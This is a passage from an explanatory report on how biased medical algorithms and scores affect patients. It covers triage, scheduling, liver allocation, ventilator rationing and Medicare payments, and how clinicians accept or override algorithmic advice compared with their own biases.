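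### Whether extra urgency helps or harms

More urgent triage can benefit patients, who are seen sooner, but Wang and colleagues call it a harm when it is based on a patient's identity rather than need. Emergency departments have limited staff and beds, so moving one patient up makes others wait longer, and unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks. The shift was under 0.1 of a triage level, so its effect on any one patient's wait would usually be small.

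Advising nurses to treat Black patients more urgently could also be a correction. If nurses underestimate how ill these patients are, the model's advice might offset part of the error. Pulse oximeters can also overstate oxygen levels in patients with dark skin, which is a medical reason to adjust. But a correction has to be about the right size and reach the right patients. A model that reacts to the word "Black" may raise the urgency just as readily for patients the nurse judged correctly as for those whose illness the nurse underestimated, and nobody has set the size of the shift to match a measured human bias.

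The evidence on accuracy is limited. Wang and colleagues could compare the models' decisions with the triage level in the hospital's records for 60 of their cases. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had. In four of the five models, the extra urgency given to the Black versions of patients brought them slightly closer to the recorded level. But the models also rated the White versions of the same patients too low, which is a reason to raise the urgency of both. The recorded levels are quick judgments by nurses and may contain the bias that a correction would need to remove.

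Other kinds of extra care are less clearly beneficial. An unnecessary mental-health assessment takes time and may lead a doctor to attribute physical symptoms to a psychological cause. An additional opioid can relieve pain or lead to dependence. GPT-5 rated patients from several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended fewer advanced tests for them, so a patient could see a doctor sooner and still be less likely to get the scan that would find the problem.

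## How scores divide appointments, organs and intensive care

The audits of language models found shifts of about a twentieth of a triage level, which hardly change one patient's wait. A small error does more damage when a score decides who gets one of a few places, because a group can then lose a large share of those places.

### Why scarcity magnifies small errors

Suppose two groups of patients are the same size and have the same needs. Their scores follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve), except that every score in group B is 0.2 standard deviations too low. A cut-off that admits half of group A admits 42% of group B, so group B loses about a sixth of its places. A cut-off that admits 3.0% of group A, as strict as the one in the care-management programme, admits about 1.9% of group B, so the same error loses group B more than a third of its places.

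The proportion grows because a strict cut-off falls in the upper tail of the curve, where few patients are above the line and many are just below it. The number of people affected still falls, from 79 in every 1,000 at the looser cut-off to 11 at the strict one. If the number of places is fixed, group A also gains the places that group B loses. For example, a hospital with room for 3.0% of all patients would admit 3.7% of group A and 2.3% of group B.

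### Double-booked appointments

Clinics lose doctors' time when patients miss appointments, so some use software that predicts who will not come and books two patients into the same slot. Samorani explains in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* that the software looks for the schedule that minimizes a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime and idle time.

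Suppose a clinic has to double-book one slot. If each of the two patients has a 10% chance of missing the appointment, both will turn up 81% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, both will turn up only 36% of the time, so the software double-books the second pair. But a patient in that pair who does come has a 60% chance of finding the other patient there too, so the longer wait falls on people who kept their appointments.

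*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) examines how scheduling software treats Black patients when they have a higher predicted risk of missing appointments. The software puts them in the worse slots more often, and their waits can be 30% longer than other patients', according to INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021). The researchers calculated these waits from simulated schedules.

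Accurate predictions can still produce this result. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes separating prediction from scheduling, so that a clinic can keep its predictions and change how it schedules patients. The standard scheduling rule aims at efficiency, while the corrected rule minimises the waiting time of the racial group that would otherwise wait longest. In simulations, the corrected rule removed the racial gap in waiting times at a similar total cost. A clinic would have to give the scheduler each patient's race, and some patients and lawyers might object to that. The clinic could also use the same predictions to decide which patients to offer reminders or transport.

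### Who gets a donated liver

Before 2018, the UK offered livers from deceased donors to transplant centres by region, and within each centre by patients' need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began offering livers from brain-dead donors to named patients across the country. It ranks most of these patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, which uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) defines it as

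score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list.

The score is meant to gain the most years of life from each liver. It combines the likely outcome of the operation with the patient's need, so patients who would soon die without a transplant rank higher.

In practice it strongly favours older patients. The table gives median predictions from a model that combined synthetic data with the records of patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit. The two age groups had equally severe liver disease by the British and European measures and the newest American one.

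| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The score counts survival only up to five years, so a 30-year-old who might live for decades with a new liver gets no credit for most of that time. Predicted survival after a transplant is almost the same for younger and older patients, so how they rank against each other depends mainly on how soon the model expects them to die without one. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely even though their disease was too mild to meet the minimum for transplantation, while many younger patients had to become critically ill first. The American and Eurotransplant schemes did not give priority by age.

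This is a bias only if the predictions are wrong or five years is an unreasonable limit. Older people may really die sooner than younger people with the same liver disease, and if so, a rule based on need should favour them. But the data behind the waiting-list predictions are limited. Few patients are still waiting after two years, so NHS Blood and Transplant's working group decided to use a simulated survival curve in the updated model. Patients also leave the data when they get a transplant, often when their risk of death is high, which makes waiting look safer than it is. The original model gave extra weight to some of the remaining patients to compensate.

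The scheme may also disadvantage patients with some diagnoses. By 2021 the committee monitoring it had heard concerns about how few named offers went to patients with liver cancer. *NLOS*, from PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (a disease that scars the bile ducts), argues that these patients wait longer and that the score does not adequately reflect their burden of illness. A longer wait does not prove an error if these patients survive longer without a transplant. But the complaint about burden is sound, because a score that counts only survival leaves out the benefit of relieving years of symptoms.

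Defenders of the scheme point to its overall results. Allen and colleagues, who include people who built and run the scheme, simulated allocation by need, by outcome and by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in these simulations, allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life. The scheme's results in practice are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* found that, depending on the year, 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

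The redistribution has been observed as well as simulated. After 2018, livers moved from younger to older patients, and death rates became more equal across ages. These results do not show how many younger patients died who would otherwise have lived. The score also directs only part of the supply. Of the 6,623 liver transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, about 2,400 followed an offer to a named patient ranked by the score. Centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped.

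NHS Blood and Transplant updated the model in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. It then opened a formal review, and British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to take part. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked for peer review of the algorithm and a clear account of how much each variable counts. Manas's *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) reported that the committee had finished by the end of 2025 and that the work was moving to implementation.

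The scheme already has one alternative for patients whom a survival score serves badly. It randomly allocates about 10% of the livers that reach the routine waiting list to people with "variant syndromes", whose need the usual measures of liver failure may not capture. Reserving a share for another group would give its members a better chance, but other patients would then wait longer, as with kidney waiting times.

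### Rationing intensive care

During the COVID-19 pandemic, US states and hospitals revised their crisis standards of care, the rules for deciding who gets a ventilator or an intensive care bed when there are not enough. Most of these rules used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. To save the most lives, they gave priority to patients with fewer points, who were thought more likely to survive.

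Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, tested the score on 111,885 intensive care stays from 2014 and 2015. A plan developed in Pennsylvania put patients with scores of 0 to 5 in its top priority tier. In that tier, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of White patients died, so the score overstated Black patients' risk. The kidney points may be partly responsible, because they depend on creatinine, which tends to be higher in Black patients with the same kidney function. That pattern led to the old race multiplier. The blood-clotting points understated Black patients' risk, since Black patients were more likely to die than White patients with the same clotting score.

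The researchers then raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, the amount needed to equalise mortality among everyone admitted. They concluded that in a severe shortage the Pennsylvania plan would have wrongly ranked Black patients lower in up to 2,601 of their 16,688 stays (15.6%). In a mild shortage the figure was 379 stays (2.3%).

The 15.6% is probably too high. It includes every Black patient with a score of 6 or 7, and the study's totals imply that 9.4% of them died, compared with 11.1% of White patients with those scores. Of White patients with a score of 8, 16.6% died. The racial gap near the cut-off is therefore equivalent to less than one SOFA point. Equalising average mortality takes a bigger adjustment because the averages include many healthier patients well below the cut-off. A hospital trying to save the most lives should instead compare patients on either side of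 the cut-off.

A well-calibrated score can also give a group lower priority if its patients arrive sicker. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, studied 498 patients scored at six Boston-area hospitals in spring 2020, when staff feared running out of ventilators. The score combined SOFA with a measure of long-term prognosis. It put 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) in the lowest-priority tier, compared with 34 of 419 others (8.1%), though it predicted death about equally well for Black and White patients. The numbers were small, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

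The hospitals never had to ration ventilators, so the researchers simulated a shortage among the 244 patients who had needed one. If only patients in the top priority tier had received ventilators, there would have been 18 additional deaths among the 41 Black patients (44%) and 58 among the 203 others (29%). A lottery giving every patient an equal chance would have caused 88 additional deaths, compared with 76 under the tier system. In a milder shortage, the lottery would have caused 23 and the tier system 8. The lottery did not consistently benefit any racial group.

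Other studies found no racial disadvantage. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* found no significant link between race or ethnicity and priority among 1,127 patients at two hospitals. It did not compare survival within each priority level, so it could have missed an error like the one Miller and colleagues found. *Simulation of New York City’s Ventilator Allocation Guideline* also found no sign of worse disparities, although most of its patients were White or non-Hispanic.

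In Rochester, New York, the effect favoured Black and Hispanic patients. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, used the records of 3,707 admissions of patients who needed a ventilator, and assumed there was one ventilator for every two patients. The table shows how many more lives each rule saved than a lottery, per 1,000 patients in each group.

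| Rule | All patients | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado (SOFA, other illnesses and age) | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Lowest SOFA score first | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York (SOFA in three tiers) | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland (SOFA and severe illness) | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

Black and Hispanic patients did well under the age-based rules partly because they were younger, with average ages of 56 and 53 compared with 64 for White patients. New York's rule produced the most equal results but saved fewer than half as many lives as the age rule. Herington and colleagues call this "levelling down", because equality would deprive Black and Hispanic patients of large gains and bring White patients only a small one. The results come from a single hospital system. The real plans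 also allow ventilators to be taken away from patients who are not improving, but the simulation did not include this.

SOFA's larger fault may be that it predicts survival poorly. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) tested it on patients starting life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals. In the ten hospitals kept for validation, its AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance, and adding age raised this to 0.62. SOFA alone predicted death rates of 13% for patients under 40 and 14% for those over 80, but the actual rates were 5% and 31%.

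Adding age did less to reduce the racial gap. Among Black patients in the same hospitals, 12.0% died, while SOFA predicted 13.6% and SOFA with age predicted 13.4%. Many states have removed age from their plans since federal civil rights officials warned in 2020 against denying care based on stereotypes about age or disability. Hermsen and colleagues argue that the law still allows plans to use age to predict survival. But a rule that ranks patients mainly by age gives the oldest almost no chance of treatment in a severe shortage. Someone who values equal chances could reject such a rule even if it saves more lives.

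### Payments based on past spending

Medicare uses a formula to divide money between Medicare Advantage insurers, who then decide what care to cover. The formula predicts each person's spending from age, other demographic details and diagnoses, and is meant to keep insurers from avoiding expensive patients. Stanford HAI explains that Medicare fits it to past spending in the traditional programme, where some racial and ethnic groups have received less care.

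Suppose adequate care for a condition costs $10,000 a year. Of 100 patients with the condition, 20 belong to group A and receive that much care, while 80 belong to group B and receive $8,000 worth. A formula fitted to these patients pays the average, $8,400, which is $1,600 less per patient than adequate care costs. An insurer with many patients from group B will not have enough money for adequate care. Adding race to the formula would make its predictions more accurate but cut the payment for group B to $8,000.

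The Stanford researchers instead set a fairer spending target for each disadvantaged group and tested two ways of reaching it. Constrained regression refits the formula so that a group's average payment meets the target. In the example, it would raise the payment for the condition to $10,000 for everyone who has it, including patients in group A. Post-processing adjusts payments after the formula is fitted, so it could add $1,600 for group B only. In tests on data from more than 4.3 million people, both methods met the targets without losing predictive performance. The researchers judged that constrained regression could bring wider benefits because it changes what Medicare pays for particular conditions.

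The researchers found the spending gaps in Medicare's records but simulated the corrected payments, and they did not measure any effect on patients' health. A larger payment does not oblige an insurer to provide more care, so they call for other policies alongside the new formula. Because payment also depends on recorded diagnoses, raising the payment for a condition gives insurers a reason to record it more often, and adds nothing for patients who have the condition but have not been diagnosed.

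## What clinicians do with a biased recommendation

A biased output harms a patient only if a person or an automatic rule acts on it. The UK's liver scheme ranks patients automatically, but most medical AI advises a clinician, who can follow, ignore or correct its advice. Clinicians may correct it more often for some patients than for others.

Suppose a model wrongly advises sending home 10 of every 100 seriously ill patients in group A and 20 of every 100 in group B. Clinicians who always follow it will send home 10 more patients from group B than from group A. If they catch half of the errors in each group, the gap falls to 5. But if they catch 80% of the errors in group A and 30% in group B, they will send home 2 patients from group A and 14 from group B, which widens the gap from 10 to 12. Uneven correction can also create a gap when the model's error rates are equal. If the model made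 10 errors in each group, the same clinicians would send home 2 patients from group A and 7 from group B.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having contrary information, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. A model that underdiagnoses a group makes errors of omission more likely, because a radiologist may look less carefully at an X-ray marked "no finding".

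Clinicians can become much less accurate when an AI recommendation is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

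Clinicians also reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithms even after learning they are more accurate. It also reports that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A hospital therefore cannot use a model's own error rates to predict how much of its bias will reach patients.

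### Orders and flags in a mental-health crisis

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether biased advice creates a disparity in the decisions of people who show none without it. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries each of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental-health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as White or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

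One group of participants got no advice. The others got advice from a language model, either an unbiased version or one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short sentences was enough to produce this bias. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

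The table gives the odds ratio for calling the police, where 1 means no difference between the groups of men. If clinicians would call the police for 40% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 means they would call for about 51% of African-American men.

| Advice | Clinicians: African-American men | Clinicians: Muslim men | Non-experts: African-American men | Non-experts: Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
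| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the biased recommendations produced statistically significant differences, among both clinicians and non-experts. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgment.

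There is strong evidence that flags weaken the model's influence, since a biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so, while a biased flag had no detectable effect. Evidence that flags remove the racial gap among clinicians is weaker. With a biased flag, the data are compatible with an odds ratio for African-American men anywhere from 0.76 to 1.65, a range that includes the 1.54 found with biased recommendations. Flags also have a drawback, because clinicians followed the unbiased model less closely when it only flagged a risk. The summaries stated race and religion openly, which may have made participants more careful to avoid bias, so their apparent lack of bias without advice may not hold in a real call centre.

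### Explanations, training and warnings

Regulators have hoped that clinicians will spot a model's errors if they can see its reasoning. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

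Half of the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. When the model was biased, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in an old patient, and a careful participant could have taken this as a warning.

| Advice | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
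| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. The data do not rule out a benefit of up to 7 points, but even that would leave clinicians less accurate than with no AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

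Biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as standard advice raised it. On these figures, a tool that was sound for 90% of patients and biased for the other 10% would raise accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on average but lower it by 11 points for that 10%. A hospital that checked only the average would consider the tool a success.

Training the users may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six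 suggestions. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after adjustment. Since only half of their cases contained errors, the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large. All the doctors had taken the same course, so the trial can't rule out that it helped somewhat. The inserted errors were also unrelated to patients' race or sex.

A specific warning may work better than general training. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified tissue samples from fictitious patients with help from a biased AI, and warnings about its errors reduced how much of the bias they adopted. It is unclear whether a warning still works after a doctor has seen it every day for a year.

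### When the advice itself is fair

A model that works equally well for every group can still widen a gap between groups. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of 46 skin diseases to doctors from 39 countries, including 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors. The doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses, then saw the model's suggestion and chose whether to adopt it. The model was right only 47% of the time, but about equally often on light and dark skin.

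Before seeing any advice, dermatologists included the correct disease among their three diagnoses for 38% of images and primary care doctors for 19%. Both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The gap was 7 points for primary care doctors who saw mostly or only White patients.

For the eight main diseases, the model's suggestions raised the accuracy of dermatologists' first-choice diagnoses from 27% to 36% and that of primary care doctors from 13% to 22%. But the accuracy gap between light and dark skin grew by 5 percentage points among primary care doctors. Since their average gain was 9 points, their accuracy on dark skin must still have risen, but by less than on light skin. The gap did not grow significantly among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, so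 they have more trouble telling a good suggestion from a bad one. If so, improving the model would not be enough, and these doctors would also need better training in diagnosing dark skin.

Wrong suggestions did little harm in this experiment, where doctors replaced a correct first choice with an incorrect suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. The design may explain the contrast with the mammogram experiment. The doctors had to commit to their own diagnoses first, and they were told in the instructions that the model was not perfectly accurate. They also learned the right answer after every image, which seldom happens so quickly in a clinic.

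Reversing the order of the three response buttons on the screen made doctors less likely to put the model's suggestion first on their list. This lowered the accuracy of their first choices by 12 points among dermatologists and 7 among primary care doctors. Both drops were larger than the 5 points by which the model had widened the skin-tone gap.

In another experiment, advice from a language model improved doctors' accuracy by similar amounts for a White male and a Black female patient. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US doctors a video of an actor describing chest discomfort. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, with the same script. The doctors answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, then consulted GPT-4 and had the chance to change their answers.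 Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman.

GPT-4's advice neither widened nor narrowed the initial gap, which favoured the Black woman. An earlier study using the same videos had found bias in doctors' answers, and Goh and colleagues suggest that their own participants may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching. GPT-4's suggestions did not vary with the patient's race or sex, so the study tested whether doctors respond differently to the same advice depending on the patient, not how they respond to biased advice. With 25 doctors in each group and a single case, it could also have missed a moderate difference.

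### Uneven overrides in real clinics

Some health systems record whether clinicians accept or change a score, so researchers can check whether clinicians correct scores unevenly in actual care. Crane-Droesch, Hanish and colleagues, in *Clinical Acumen or Biased Clinicians?*, studied about 106,000 Medicare patients of primary care doctors at the University of Pennsylvania. Medicare required the clinics to give each patient a risk score to guide enrolment in a care management programme, and to let clinicians adjust that score.

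Clinicians were 1.4 percentage points less likely to review the scores of Black patients than those of White patients. When they did review a score, they raised it slightly more for Black patients. Black patients were also 0.5 percentage points more likely to join the programme, and remained more likely to join after accounting for the score, the clinician and other factors. Joining was associated with having had a review, but not with the size of the adjustment. More reviews might therefore have brought in more Black patients, though this cannot be established from the data.

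The upward adjustments resemble the small correction that doctors made to the cost-based score studied by Obermeyer and colleagues. These adjustments would be right if the Pennsylvania score understated how ill Black patients were. But Crane-Droesch and colleagues used the score itself as their measure of patients' health, so they could not test whether the adjustments made it more accurate.

*Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.85 million alerts shown to 512 primary care clinicians in New York. Many such alerts follow simple rules and are not AI. Clinicians acted on only 14.65% of the alerts, so most advice, good or bad, changed nothing. After the researchers adjusted for the particular alert and the clinician, response rates did not differ significantly by patients' race. They were slightly lower for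 female patients than for male patients, even with the type of alert held constant.

The larger differences were in which alerts appeared. Relative to preventive-care alerts, Black patients triggered medication alerts less than half as often as White patients, and alerts about social conditions about two and a half times as often. Clinicians rarely acted on the social alerts. Even if clinicians respond to each kind of alert the same way for every patient, a group whose alerts are mostly of a kind they ignore will benefit less from the system. Some of the imbalance may reflect real differences in patients' needs, and the researchers did not assess whether each alert was appropriate.

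### Why experience may not expose the error

Doctors see whether their patients recover, so they could in principle learn that a model is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do, in two experiments with a fictitious disease. In the first, 105 doctors saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

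The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Another 118 doctors still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated it at 68 and 47 when the correct answer was zero.

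At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. The wrong label would produce a real difference in health that would seem to confirm it. Real doctors know far more about their patients and diseases than those in the experiment did. Deferring to the AI may have been reasonable at first, when the doctors in the experiment had no other information, but by the end they had seen 60 outcomes.

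### How decisions become training data

A feedback loop arises when a model's advice changes care and developers train the next model on the resulting records. Suppose a developer used the recoveries in that first experiment to predict who would get better, without accounting for who got the drug. The new model would learn that patients labelled "less sensitive" do badly, and it might again discourage clinicians from treating them. Comparing treated patients only with other treated patients would expose the mistake.

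A prediction can be self-fulfilling when clinicians act on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a high chance of death for a patient. The clinical team therefore offers supportive care instead of life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If the model overestimated the risk for one group, deaths in that group would make it look accurate.

A feedback loop can also be self-negating, meaning that acting on a prediction prevents the predicted outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Retraining it on these outcomes can then remove a useful warning. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of an emergency, which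 extra care reduces to 25%. The retrained model predicts 25%, so the patients fall below the threshold for extra care, and without that care their risk returns to 40%. A group for whom doctors had ignored the warnings would keep its high risk scores.

The evidence for such loops in medical AI is mostly theoretical or simulated. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions, in which models that predicted death or kidney injury could impair their own later performance and that of other models. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* treats the loop as a practical problem for the Scottish score it describes, because family doctors could already see the previous version's scores and act on them while the new version's data accumulated.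 Neither work measured a loop that widened a gap between groups in real care.

### Injury to real patients

The best-documented injuries come from biased measurements and formulas, not from AI advice. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites research linking pulse oximeters' racial errors to a higher risk of death from undetected low oxygen, and the old kidney equation to delays in joining the transplant list. The kidney evidence is particularly concrete because the US transplant network has identified individual candidates who lost waiting time. It is less certain that oximeter errors caused deaths, since patients with undetected low oxygen may also have been sicker in other ways.

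Evidence about AI advice is less direct. The experiments on crisis calls, respiratory failure, skin disease and chest pain used written cases, photographs or actors, so no patient's care depended on the answers. The same is true of *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a randomised study of critical care doctors that measured only simulated health outcomes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (September 2026) notes that most randomised studies of diagnostic help from language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. The Pennsylvania and New York studies used records of real care, but measured reviews, enrolment and responses to alerts rather than patients' health. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure harm to health either.

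Such experiments could overstate the danger, because they give clinicians little information and far more wrong advice than a good tool would, or understate it, because participants were not tired or busy with other patients. In practice, injuries are hard to recognise one at a time. When a model wrongly rates a patient as low-risk, the error will usually look like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and many researchers do not look for a pattern. According to *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, only 5 of 84 studies of decision support in surgery reported any analysis of equity.

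A study of patient outcomes could randomly assign hospitals or wards to use an existing tool, a corrected version or no tool, because researchers could not ethically give patients advice they knew to be biased. It would need to record the model's recommendation, the clinician's action and the outcome for every patient. It would also have to use an outcome that is recorded regardless of the advice, such as death, rather than a diagnosis that doctors make only after an alert.

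Enrolling enough patients is the hardest requirement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the death rate from 10% to 11% in one group, a simple trial comparing two versions of a tool would need about 14,700 patients from that group on each version. If the group made up 12% of all patients, the trial would have to include about 245,000 people, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. Researchers could measure delays in treatment in a smaller trial instead, but they would then have to infer the effect on survival.

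## Biased algorithms and biased clinicians compared

A hospital that withdraws a biased model usually goes back to the unaided judgment of its clinicians, who have biases of their own. Suppose the model misses an illness 5 percentage points more often in one group of patients than in another. Withdrawing it widens the gap if clinicians working alone have a gap of 10 points, and narrows it if theirs is 2 points. Researchers have measured both kinds of bias many times, but rarely in a way that allows a direct comparison.

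### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires the clinicians and the model to judge the same patients and make the same decision, and much of the research does not meet this requirement. In hospital records, a racial gap in treatment can come from biased judgment, but also from differences in illness, in what patients ask for and in which hospital they use. A counterfactual audit of a language model excludes those other causes because it changes only the patient's identity. If hospital records show a 17-point gap and an audit shows none, the model is not necessarily fairer than the doctors, because the same doctors might also have shown no gap on the same written test.

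The comparison also needs an outcome that neither the algorithm's bias nor the clinician's has shaped. Doctors' bias can enter the records through their diagnoses and their choices of whom to test, so deaths and patients' own reports of pain are better standards.

The last requirement is a realistic baseline, meaning the care patients would get without the algorithm. That could be an experienced specialist, a tired junior doctor at night, a crude cut-off on a form or a wait of several months. People with no access to a dermatologist could still benefit from a skin-diagnosis model that is less accurate than a dermatologist.

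### Clinicians' record on pain

No laboratory test can confirm pain, so treatment depends partly on whether the clinician believes the patient. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites an emergency-department study in which 57% of Black patients with a fractured limb received pain relief, compared with 74% of White patients who reported similar pain. Black patients were therefore about 1.7 times as likely to receive none. In another study, doctors underestimated pain, relative to patients' own ratings, for 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients. Among people whose cancer had spread or returned, 35% of patients from racial minorities received the pain medication that World Health Organization guidelines recommend, compared with 50% of other patients.

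The evidence on sex is less consistent. Young and Matthews cite an emergency-department study of men and women with similar pain scores, in which 60% of women and 67% of men received some pain relief, and 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. Women also waited longer. But in an experiment with simulated back-pain patients, only female clinicians were more likely to suggest antidepressants and mental-health referrals for women than for men.

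These gaps do not show which group got the right treatment. Hoffman and colleagues think doctors most likely overprescribed to White patients and underprescribed to Black patients. More opioids can also be a sign of worse care. *"Morbus Mediterraneus" and its impact on medical care in Germany* describes American research from 2024 in which Black surgical patients were 74% more likely than White patients to get opioids alone, without the other painkillers that improve pain control and reduce dependence. A model that tried to correct past undertreatment by recommending more opioids for Black patients could worsen that disparity.

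### False beliefs and pain ratings

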